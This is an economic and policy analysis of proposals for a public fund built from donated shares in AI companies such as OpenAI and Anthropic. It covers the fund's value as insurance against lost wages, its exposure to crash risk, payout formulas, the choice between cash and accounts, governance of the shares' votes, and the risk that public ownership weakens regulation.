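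Waiting to sell shares after a company lists can be expensive. The AI chipmaker Cerebras listed about six months before Anthropic, and its shares had fallen sharply by early November, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Employees who kept their shares lost much of the benefit of the listing.

Donors may also want the fund to keep its shares. Universal Asset Owners, which writes for large investors, suggests that a public stake could support the valuation of a company whose shares don't yet trade on the stock market. If the government sold as soon as it could, investors would have reason to doubt that valuation. The donation agreement should therefore give the fund a clear right to sell, and the fund should publish its sales schedule in advance so that investors don't take each sale as a sign that officials know something bad about the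 company.

### AI shares as insurance against lower wages

People who live on their wages have the most to lose if AI can do their work cheaply, and AI companies could make their largest profits in that future. If so, AI shares would act as a kind of insurance for workers, rising in value as wages fell. If AI disappointed, the shares would do badly, but people would still have their jobs.

The table uses invented numbers to show two equally likely futures for a worker who earns $50,000 a year. In this example, the fund holds $20,000 per person, roughly what Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion would come to, and pays out 4% of its value every year.

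| | AI replaces a lot of work | AI disappoints and jobs hold up |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker's wage** | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| **Fund of AI shares only** | Grows to $36,000 and pays $1,440 | Falls to $8,000 and pays $320 |
| **Broad index fund** | Grows to $24,000 and pays $960 | Stays at $20,000 and pays $800 |
| **Half AI shares, half index** | Grows to $30,000 and pays $1,200 | Falls to $14,000 and pays $560 |

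Each of the three funds pays $880 on average, but the fund of AI shares pays $480 more than the index fund if the worker's wage falls and $480 less if it doesn't. Most people would prefer the AI shares, because $480 is worth more to someone who has just lost $15,000 a year.

It would still replace only a small part of the lost wage, and OpenAI's suggested gift is far smaller than the fund in this example. If the $42.6 billion stake grew tenfold, a 4% payout would be about $17 billion a year. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so that payout would equal about 0.14% of their pay. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that such a fund is either based on hype or "not nearly enough to cover the damage". The second criticism is hard to dispute for a 5% gift from one company.

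Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, works out the insurance argument in an economic model. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper, and according to the preface, a separate result about blocking AI development contains an error. In the model, a sudden leap in AI has a small chance of happening each year. In the main example, the leap makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier level, and other companies' to only 1.2 times.

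Investors in the model will pay extra for AI shares because these do well when times are bad. If a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and no risk of causing human extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the difference almost disappears.

If Chen is right, the price of AI shares already includes a charge for the insurance. A public fund that keeps its AI shares pays that charge, because it could sell them to investors who want the insurance and buy cheaper shares instead. But households in the model can't buy founders' shares or shares in companies that haven't listed yet, so a fund with donated OpenAI shares would give ordinary people some of the insurance they can't buy. It couldn't fully insure them, because some of the gains may go to the owners of companies that don't exist yet.

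Chen's model assumes that AI shares will gain when households lose, so it isn't evidence that they will. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from real companies. They measured how the share prices of 1,784 listed American companies moved in weeks when the use of AI agents grew faster or slower, then counted the companies' job advertisements. Companies whose shares did better when agent use grew faster later had lower growth in job advertisements. A difference of one standard deviation in this share-price response, which is typical between companies, went with 2.11% lower growth over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine.

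The effect was concentrated in junior jobs. This fits the insurance argument, which depends on shareholders gaining from the same change that reduces hiring. But the effect is small, advertised wages didn't fall, and a comparison between companies can't show whether the country as a whole has fewer jobs.

The study also supports owning more than AI developers, because it covers companies in every major industry. AI could replace a lot of work while competition keeps AI developers' prices and profits low. The gains would then go to customers and to the companies that use AI, so a fund that owned only OpenAI would be poor insurance against lost work. A broad index would do better because it would include companies that use AI.

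### When share prices and jobs fall together

The insurance fails if a crash in AI shares also causes job losses, because the fund of AI shares would then pay little when workers were short of money. Suppose a recession cuts the worker's wage to $45,000, AI shares lose 80% of their value and the index loses 40%. The fund of AI shares would pay $160, while the index fund would pay $480.

After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and American unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3% by mid-2003. An AI crash could also spread to the rest of the economy. Companies would stop building data centres, lenders would lose money on them, and people whose savings had shrunk would spend less.

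The economist Storm argues in *Russell's Teapot* (2026) that the AI boom is a bubble in its final stage. Storm points to AI companies running short of cash, a developing price war, and private lenders with too much money in software firms and data centres. Storm also thinks the boom would end even without these problems, because AI tools will do little for productivity. That last claim is hard to reconcile with how quickly people have adopted the tools. Borri and colleagues report that the amount of text and code passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models, rose more than twentyfold in the year to September 2026. But heavy use doesn't guarantee profits, and a price war could hurt shareholders even if the tools are excellent.

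Jobs and share prices could also fall together because AI works well. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of the financial risks of rapid AI adoption, recommends a public fund that owns part of the returns on AI infrastructure. It also recommends that regulators test whether lenders could survive if AI suddenly cut the revenue of technology and services companies. A broad index includes many of those companies, so diversifying wouldn't fully protect the fund.

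Investors faced a milder form of this risk in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, fell by 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. It had not fallen by more than 10% two months in a row since 2008. At the end of November it was 35.5% below its June peak but still 33% higher than at the start of the year.

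If a fund had received $30 billion of shares on 30 September and kept them, it would have had $22.4 billion two months later, assuming the shares followed this index. Selling a third at once, a third at the end of October and the rest at the end of November would have raised about $25.9 billion. Selling everything on the first day would have raised the full $30 billion, if the sale itself didn't lower the price. But the same index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and its June peak, and a fund that sold in January would have missed that gain. Selling gradually makes the result depend less on the date of the gift, though it doesn't reliably earn more.

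The choice of companies mattered too. Nvidia lost 25% in November, while Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, lost less than 1%. According to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (2026), the reinstatement of one chief executive later that month sent chip stocks soaring, but a new sell-off erased most of the gain the next day. On 4 December the chip index fell 6.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

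Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market are a better guide than chipmakers to how shares in AI developers would behave. The company sold its shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). On 24 November the shares closed at $81.91, as Faridi reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). Inquisitr found no clear cause for that day's fall in *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). By early December the shares had recovered to $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

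A fund's 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $74.7 billion when trading opened, $54.9 billion five days later and $80.2 billion in early December. Each American's share would have risen from about $160 to $235 in less than two weeks. Basing payouts on the fund's average value over several years would smooth out such swings, but a fall that lasted for years would still reduce payouts.

### Loss-making companies at high prices

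Prospect objects that the public could end up with a share of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". It also doubts that the boom is as large as it looks, because AI companies and their suppliers finance each other. In 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Deals like this can make demand for chips look stronger than it would be if OpenAI had to pay from its revenue.

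OpenAI and Anthropic have spent far more than they have earned. Universal Asset Owners puts OpenAI's data centre commitments at more than $1.4 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, even though its revenue grew twelvefold. Anthropic has since announced a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but Prospect says many observers are extremely sceptical of it. A company that grows this fast can be worth a lot before it makes steady profits. But its share price then depends on forecasts, and a small change in those can wipe out much of its value.

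Supporters of donated shares can reply, as Sanders does about his levy, that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for them. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, says one of the first questions the government must answer is whether it would buy the shares or receive them some other way. If it borrowed $42.6 billion to buy OpenAI shares and they became worthless, taxpayers would still owe that money.

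The reply is weaker once the fund is free to sell. A fund that was given OpenAI shares and keeps them when it could sell them for $42.6 billion takes the same risk as a fund that spends $42.6 billion in cash on them. Anyone who thinks AI companies are overpriced should therefore want the government to accept the shares and sell them quickly.

Nobody knows whether AI shares are overpriced, which is a good reason for the fund to sell most of them on a fixed schedule and keep a limited part as insurance. If the fund held 20% in AI shares and the rest in a broad index, an 80% fall in the AI shares would cost it 16% of its value, plus whatever it lost on the index.

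## How would the fund pay out, and how much would each American get?

A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $9 a year at the company's latest valuation. Senator Sanders's fund, which would own half of every large AI company, would pay about $1,000. OpenAI didn't suggest a payout rate, so both figures use the 5% a year in Sanders's bill. The formula is:

**yearly payment = fund value × payout rate ÷ number of people**

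About 342 million people live in the United States, so if the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $15 a year for every $100 billion in the fund.

### Payments at current prices

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the suggested 5% donation was worth $42.6 billion. If the government sold the stake and shared out the money, each person would get about $125. If the fund instead paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each person's annual payment would be about $6.

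OpenAI's valuation has since risen to $1.25 trillion, according to a November figure in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $183 per American or $9 a year.

Anthropic hasn't offered the fund any shares, but its stock now trades publicly. On 4 December its shares stood about 45% above their $83 offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that price, about $120 a share, 5% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares would be worth $80.4 billion and pay each person about $12 a year.

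News reports disagree about Anthropic's total value. When the shares closed at $97 after their first day of trading, Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the company at $1.3 trillion, while ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced an earlier gap of this kind to different share counts. The lower values use the count in the company's filing, while the higher ones are "fully diluted", meaning they also include shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees. On the higher count, a 5% stake would be worth about $108 billion and pay each American $16 a year instead of $12. A donation agreement would need to specify which count it uses.

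| Fund | Value | Each person's share, paid once | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5% of OpenAI, March 2026** | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | $4 |
| **5% of OpenAI, November 2026** | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 | $5 |
| **5% of Anthropic at $120 a share** | $80.4 billion | $235 | $12 | $7 |
| **5% of both at the latest prices** | $142.9 billion | $418 | $21 | $13 |
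| **5% of all large AI companies** | $700 billion | $2,047 | $102 | $61 |
| **50% of all large AI companies** | $7 trillion | $20,468 | $1,023 | $614 |

The last two rows use Sanders's estimate, which implies the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion in total. If he is right, a 5% donation could pay each American only about $100 a year, even if every company on his list took part. All these amounts are before tax and running costs. They also assume the fund can sell shares at the quoted price, which would be harder for the larger stakes.

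### Pay people now or let the fund grow first

A fund that starts paying immediately grows more slowly. Suppose it begins with $62.5 billion and earns 7% a year after inflation, roughly the long-run return on American shares. If it pays out 5% of its value every year, it grows by only 2% a year. Each person gets $9 in the first year and about $222 in total over the first 20 years, by which time the yearly payment has risen to about $14. If the fund pays nothing for 20 years, it grows to about $242 billion and can then pay everyone $35 a year. Total payments under the delayed plan would overtake those under the immediate one about 30 years after the fund starts, too late for many of today's retirees.

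To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the fund would have to spend $342 billion a year. It would need $6.84 trillion to do that at a 5% payout rate, or $11.4 trillion at 3%. The number of years it takes to get there is:

**years = ln(target ÷ starting value) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate − payout rate)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the payout rate is zero while the fund withholds payments. The table shows results for a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion, and a 5% stake in all large AI companies, worth $700 billion. Growth is adjusted for inflation, and the population stays constant.

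| Starting fund and yearly growth | Years to $6.84 trillion, nothing paid out | Years to $6.84 trillion, 5% paid out | Years to $11.4 trillion, nothing paid out | Years to $11.4 trillion, 3% paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 7%** | 69 | 237 | 77 | 133 |
| **OpenAI, 10%** | 49 | 96 | 55 | 77 |
| **OpenAI, 20%** | 26 | 34 | 29 | 33 |
| **All large AI companies, 7%** | 34 | 115 | 41 | 71 |
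| **All large AI companies, 10%** | 24 | 47 | 29 | 41 |
| **All large AI companies, 20%** | 13 | 16 | 15 | 18 |

Growth of 20% a year for decades is very unlikely. For 5% of OpenAI to be worth $6.84 trillion, the whole company would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The fund could sell the shares and buy a broad index, but then 7% annual growth would be a more sensible guess. A gift from one company is therefore very unlikely to pay $1,000 a year during the working life of anyone who has a job today.

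Still, there are political reasons to start paying early. Voters may not defend a fund that has never paid them, and a future Congress might use the money for something else. Alaska paid its first dividend only six years after its 1976 vote. Alternatively, Congress could delay the first payment until it reached a worthwhile amount, such as $100. At 7% growth, a fund that started with OpenAI's 5% would need about 35 years to pay that much.

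### A percentage of value or only realised income

Basing payments on realised income, as Alaska once did, would work badly for AI shares because price rises on shares the fund still held wouldn't count. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) that AI companies wouldn't pay normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund's income would therefore come mainly from selling shares, and its managers could raise the payment just before an election by selling more.

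If the payout is a percentage of the fund's market value, managers can't change it by choosing when to sell, but the fund still needs cash to pay it. Fortune (2026) describes Sanders's $1,000 as coming from an "expected 5% dividend from the AI companies", but the 5% is a limit on what Congress can spend, and the companies might pay much less. For the fund to collect $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half and would get the same amount.

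Companies in the S&P 500 pay out a little over 1% of their value in dividends each year. At 1%, Sanders's fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person. To pay each person the full $1,000, it would have to sell about $280 billion of shares a year. The bill doesn't require these sales, so the cheque could be much smaller than Sanders describes.

Under a percentage rule, payments also fall whenever share prices do, unless the rule uses the fund's average value over several years. In the next table, the fund has been worth $20,000 per person for some years, then loses 45% of its value and doesn't recover.

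| Year | Fund value per person | 5% of that year's value | 5% of the three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **2** | $11,000 | $550 | $850 |
| **3** | $11,000 | $550 | $700 |

In the fourth year, the fund pays $550 under both rules. Averaging gives families two more years to adjust to the cut but doesn't prevent it. But averaging also requires the fund to pay out an extra $450 per person, about 4% of what it has left, while prices are low.

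The U.S. Senate bill would average the fund's month-end values over a single fiscal year. That protects people against one bad day on the stock market but not against a bad year. Congress would spend the money during that same year, so nobody would know the exact spending limit until the year was over. Alaska avoids this by using values from earlier years. For companies without a stock market price, the Treasury could use the most recent transaction and would have to update the value at least once a year. If OpenAI's business deteriorated between funding rounds, the fund might keep paying out based on the company's old value.

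The choice between paying out 3% and 5% a year determines how much today's recipients get compared with later ones. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it shrinks by 1% a year when it pays out 5% and grows by 1% when it pays out 3%. From a starting value of $20,000 per person, the 5% rule pays $1,000 a year at first and about $740 after 30 years. The 3% rule, which is close to Norway's, pays $600 a year at first, overtakes the 5% rule in about the 26th year, and pays about $810 after 30 years.

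### Cash for individuals or money for public services

Neither OpenAI nor Sanders settled whether the money would go to individuals or to public services. The findings in Sanders's bill cite Alaska's fund, which pays individuals, and a Texas fund that distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year.

Everyone can see whether they got a cash payment, and people know better than Congress whether they need a car repair or a dentist. But the argument for cash is weaker when the fund is small. Five per cent of a $62.5 billion fund is about $3.1 billion a year, or $9 for each of 342 million people. Hardly anyone would notice $9, and sending the payments would use up some of the money. The same $3.1 billion could pay $1,000 each to 3.1 million people or support one public service.

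Congress would also have to decide how a citizen dividend affects taxes and benefits. Alaskans owe federal income tax on their dividend. If the national payment were taxable too, someone in the 22% tax bracket would keep $780 of $1,000, while someone earning too little to owe income tax would keep all of it. But if the payment counted as income for food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, some of the poorest families could lose part of their benefits. The law could exclude the payment from those calculations.

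### Children and residents who aren't citizens

The 342 million in the formula includes everyone who lives in the country. If fewer people qualify, each of them gets more. Roughly 24 million residents aren't citizens, and roughly 72 million are children. If the fund had $342 billion to pay out in a year:

- everyone would get $1,000 if all residents qualified
- citizens would get about $1,075 if non-citizens didn't qualify
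- adults would get about $1,270 if children didn't qualify
- adult citizens would get nearly $1,400 if nobody else qualified

Leaving out children would mostly move money from parents to adults without children. A couple with two children would get $4,000 if the whole family qualified and about $2,530 if only the parents did. Alaska includes children and usually pays their share to their parents. A national fund could instead save that share until the children grew up.

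OpenAI's proposal covers "every citizen", which would exclude noncitizens who have worked and paid taxes in the United States for decades. Including all legal residents would reduce the payment to citizens by less than 7%, so the exclusion makes little financial difference, though some voters may care more about the principle. Sanders's bill is unclear on whether noncitizens would qualify, since it mentions both payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone "in the United States".

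### A common fund or an account for each person

The government could also divide the shares among capital accounts instead of keeping them in a common fund. With Sanders's $7 trillion, each person could have an account of about $20,000 or a payment of about $1,000 a year.

The account would be much more useful to someone who needs a large sum now, for example to train for a new job. But a 25-year-old who spent the $20,000 would have nothing left, while one who let it grow at 7% a year after inflation would have about $300,000 at 65. In a common fund, both would still get their yearly payments, which could matter a great deal if AI takes over most work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who have little saved during such a transition might be unable to support themselves afterwards. Limits on withdrawals would reduce this danger but also make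 the account less useful in an emergency.

The two designs treat later generations differently. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. With a common fund, the government adds them to the number of recipients, which reduces everyone's payment by about 1%. With capital accounts, it would need about $72 billion in new money each year to give each baby $20,000. People could also leave their accounts to their children, so some babies would inherit several shares while others started with one.

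A legislature can reduce a citizen dividend in an ordinary budget, as Alaska's has done, but would find it much harder to take money out of millions of private accounts.

#### Trump Accounts

The United States already has investment accounts for children. Trump Accounts began accepting money on 4 July 2026, and the government contributes $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. According to the White House, the index funds in the accounts can't charge fees of more than 0.10% a year, and children generally can't withdraw anything before they turn 18. If the $1,000 grew 7% a year after inflation, it would become about $3,400 in 18 years.

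If a family also contributed the maximum of $5,000 a year for 18 years, its child would have about $173,000, more than 50 times as much as a child who got only the government's $1,000. The newsletter writer cenksidar, in *Every citizen a shareholder*, calls the programme possibly "the most important ownership idea to come out of Washington in a generation". But the journalist Rana Foroohar said in On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?* that the accounts "ain’t gonna close the wealth gap". The contribution rules support Foroohar's view, since wealthy families can afford to add much more than poor ones.

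Donated AI shares could give every child the same additional amount. If a charity sold $62.5 billion of OpenAI shares and divided the cash among 72 million children, each would get about $870. A newborn's $870 would grow to about $2,900 by age 18. That is more noticeable than $9 a year, but only because the country's 270 million adults would get nothing.

Bessent favoured using the accounts for any AI shares. They have a practical advantage over Lutnick's sovereign wealth fund because they already exist. Mueller reports that officials dropped the broader idea of a sovereign wealth fund in 2025 amid concerns about the national debt.

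#### Vance and "pre-distribution"

Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance has said he prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. The Berggruen Institute's *Universal Capital* defines predistribution as sharing wealth "as it is being produced" rather than letting it accumulate unequally and redistributing it later. This usually means giving people assets that earn income, instead of taxing the owners of those assets every year and sending out the money.

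Either Bessent's accounts or Lutnick's fund could give people a stake, so Vance's preference doesn't settle the choice between them. On a podcast, Vance said that Trump supported a sovereign wealth fund that could buy shares in AI companies, according to Telecomlive's *Trump open to ‘Sovereign Wealth’ fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance*. Taxpayers would presumably have to pay for those purchases.

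The difference between pre-distribution and cash is also smaller than it sounds. If a common fund sends everyone $1,000 a year, the cheque looks the same as one financed by taxes, except that the amount depends on share prices. A gift of OpenAI shares would also redistribute wealth from the company's current owners, and only the company's future growth would be shared in advance.

#### Anthropic's universal accounts

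In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" in its Economic Policy Framework. It wants Congress to make the children's accounts permanent and extend them, first to young adults starting work and people in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Account holders could withdraw money to retrain, move or gain a qualification, which would make these accounts more flexible than Trump Accounts.

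Anthropic also wants the accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that existing accounts can hold only index funds and "not a stake in AI companies". This is true of direct stakes, but eight technology companies with significant AI activities, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A child with $1,000 in an S&P 500 index fund therefore has more than $400 in those eight companies. Direct stakes would mainly add private companies such as OpenAI, along with more risk.

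Anthropic recommends starting the accounts while unemployment is still around 5%, so that they have time to grow. It acknowledges that the accounts "cannot alone compensate for permanent job loss that happens soon" and would need to accompany other income support. It lists AI sovereign wealth funds only among the options for unemployment above historical peaks, and writes that it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. It also doesn't say how many of its own shares, if any, it would contribute to the accounts.

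A common fund could also pay adults in cash and put children's payments into accounts, like the hybrid Altman reportedly had in mind. If the fund paid $1,000 a year into a child's account, the child would have about $34,000 at 18, assuming 7% annual growth after inflation. With the $9 a year from OpenAI's 5%, the child would have about $310.

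## Who would control the fund, and would ownership weaken regulation?

OpenAI's April paper did not specify who would manage the Public Wealth Fund or vote its shares. Whoever managed it, the government would both own part of the AI companies and regulate them. The government already has an interest in their profits because it taxes them. A small stake without votes would add little to that interest, while a 50% stake with votes, as in Senator Sanders's bill, would add far more.

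### Who could vote the shares

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on a few large decisions, such as mergers. They don't decide when to release an AI model, but the directors they elect can replace the chief executive who does.

| Who holds control | Who appoints them | Who can dismiss them | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Treasury** | The president chooses the secretary and the Senate confirms the choice | The president, for any reason | Treasury officials |
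| **An independent board like Canada's** | The federal government, after consulting the provinces | The federal government, for cause | The board's investment staff |
| **The commission in Sanders's bill** | The president, from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent | The president, but only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The commission |
| **Citizens** | Nobody appoints the voters, but someone must appoint the fund's managers | Depends on the law | Citizens, by instructing the fund |

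If the Treasury held the shares, the president would in effect control the votes. The government's existing stakes work much like this, except that they are spread across several agencies with no single body in charge. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion across the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a development finance agency. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, complains that there are no rules on what an administration can buy, what it must disclose or when it can sell. Lincicome works at the libertarian Cato Institute and wants the government to sell all its stakes.

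Canada's public pension fund has more protection from politicians. Its board hires its own managers, sets its own investment policy and keeps more than C$700 billion legally separate from the government's budget, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research centre. The federal government can't change the fund's governing law without broad agreement from the provinces. A US fund would lack that protection, because any later Congress could rewrite its law in an ordinary bill.

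Since 2002, a trust with an independent board of seven trustees has invested pension money for American railroad workers. Unions choose three trustees, railroads choose three, and those six choose the seventh. The president has no role. But a fund for every citizen wouldn't have two obvious groups to choose its trustees, as railroad pensions do.

The commissioners in Sanders's bill would serve five-year terms. According to the U.S. Senate text, they would have to sell any shares in AI companies, couldn't have worked for one in the previous two years and couldn't take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would also have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules are much stricter than any that apply to the government's current stakes.

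But the commission would be less independent than it looks. The Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled Congress and the White House could pick all seven members, even though at most four could belong to it. The terms aren't staggered, so one president could fill every seat at once. The members' protection against dismissal may not last, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop presidents from firing officials.

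Four of the seven commissioners could decide how to cast half the votes in every large AI company. They would also choose as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this "conflicts with the financial interests of the company". The bill bars directors of AI companies from the commission but elsewhere requires reports on commissioners who serve as directors, so it is unclear whether commissioners could take the seats themselves.

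The published text of Sanders's bill gives the fund's voting rights to the commission, not to citizens, although Fortune (2026) described the plan as giving "ordinary Americans voting rights". A law could let citizens vote directly. The fund might send each adult a ballot and divide its votes in proportion to the answers. If 60% of respondents opposed a merger, the fund would cast 60% of its votes against it.

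The weakness would be low turnout. If 3% of the country's 270 million adults voted, about eight million people would decide for everyone, and AI companies could afford to advertise to them. A broad fund might also have to vote on thousands of company ballots a year. Citizens could more realistically choose among a few general voting policies, such as "follow the directors" or "put safety first". Some large American fund managers already let investors do this.

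### What non-voting shares prevent

If the fund held non-voting shares, officials couldn't use them to elect a political ally to OpenAI's board or force through a merger. This protection would be especially valuable for companies that make chatbots. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* points out that the government would own part of the companies that shape "what Americans ask, read, write, and believe". Officials with enough votes could push for directors who wanted a chatbot to give friendlier answers about the president.

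With a passive stake, the public would also give up the power to vote against a reckless chief executive's allies on the board or oppose a takeover it thought dangerous. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose work Sanders drew on, expect a voluntary deal between Trump and the AI companies to produce this kind of stake. They object that people would receive money "in place of any democratic say".

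The Intel deal shows another way to limit votes. The government received ordinary voting shares but agreed to vote as Intel's directors recommend. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government can still vote freely when a proposal would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with it, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. In August 2025, shortly before the government took its stake, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said it would hold non-voting shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

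Requiring the government to vote with the directors helps them more than giving it non-voting shares would. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, the government owns 100, and some investors want to pass a proposal that the directors oppose. The investors need 451 of the other 900 votes if the government's shares are non-voting, but 501, or about 56%, if the government must vote with the directors. If the government owned 50% of the shares and had to vote with the directors, investors could never outvote them.

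In *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Tierney (2025) calls the Intel arrangement a "silent partner" model and argues that taxpayers took on risk without control. Intel also escaped some conditions of its earlier grants, including the government's right to take money back if the company missed its commitments. To stay neutral, a fund could instead cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

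But officials can influence a company even if the government's shares carry no votes, by offering it contracts or threatening its customers with tariffs. Non-voting shares also rise and fall in value, so the government would still have a financial reason to protect the company.

### The dispute over Social Security's reserves

Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 introduced a payroll tax to fund old-age pensions, and its designers expected the tax to raise much more than the pensions would cost in the early years. They projected a reserve of $47 billion by 1980, which was more than the federal debt at the time. There might not have been enough government bonds for the reserve to buy, which raised the question of what else it could own.

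According to the Hoover Institution, policymakers debated whether to invest Social Security's reserves in private shares and corporate bonds. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers strongly opposed this, as did Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who supported Social Security but feared that such a large portfolio would give Washington too much economic and political power. In Senate hearings, he questioned Arthur Altmeyer of the Social Security Board, which ran the programme, about how the government might invest the reserves and what influence it would gain over American business. Many supporters of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal economic reforms were also worried.

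Congress limited Social Security's reserves to special Treasury securities, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan to build a big fund. The program came to pay each year's pensions mainly from that year's taxes. This avoided the political danger, but workers' contributions never earned the returns on American shares. OpenAI's proposal is meant to help people who were left out of those returns.

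The 1930s dispute was about power rather than fairness to shareholders, because the government would have bought its shares with payroll taxes. Vandenberg's objection would therefore apply to OpenAI's fund even if the companies donated their shares. The same objection came up in 1999, when President Clinton proposed investing part of Social Security's reserves in the stock market. Federal Reserve Chair Alan Greenspan doubted that anyone could protect such a large fund from political direction, and Congress didn't adopt the plan.

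Congress has already limited political control over one large government-run fund. The Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement plan for federal workers and the armed forces, holds about $1 trillion, much of it in index funds. The law forbids the plan's board from voting the shares, so private investment managers vote them. A national fund could copy this rule, although that would give a lot of influence to whichever managers the government hired. The federal plan also owns small parts of thousands of companies, so officials gain little by helping any one of them. A fund made up largely of donated OpenAI shares would be harder to keep out of politics, because officials would have more to gain by helping OpenAI.

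### How ownership could weaken regulation

The argument that ownership leads to weaker rules has four steps:

1. The government gains when the value of the AI companies rises.
2. A strict safety rule or a blocked model release lowers that value.
3. Officials who impose the rule therefore reduce the value of the public's shares and, later, people's payments.
4. This gives officials a reason to soften the rule, delay it or drop it.

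In July, when the White House was deciding how widely OpenAI could release its most powerful models, Axios wrote that a stake in the company would give the government a "vested interest" in that decision. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* adds that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that a government with such a stake becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public interest. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that government offices buying software might also favor a company the government partly owns.

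The second step doesn't always hold. A rule that prevents a terrible accident could make AI companies more valuable, and expensive safety tests can protect large companies from smaller competitors. The conflict is most serious when a rule costs the companies money now and its benefits go mainly to other people.

The fourth step depends on who would lose money. A safety official wouldn't if OpenAI's shares fell, but the president who can dismiss that official answers to voters who might. If a decision lowered a fund's value by 10%, a $9 yearly payment from OpenAI's suggested gift would eventually fall by 90 cents. Sanders's $1,000 payment would fall by $100, or $400 for a family of four. People would notice a loss that large, and AI companies would certainly point it out.

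#### Bailouts

The government might also be more willing to rescue a failing company that it partly owned. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House for assurances that it wouldn't bail out OpenAI or its competitors. Quartz quotes her warning that a company could "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets" and then demand public money to prevent an economic crash. Warren later pressed the Senate Banking Committee to question Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the risks. Bessent heads the council of regulators responsible for spotting dangers to the financial system and has also been negotiating over the AI shares.

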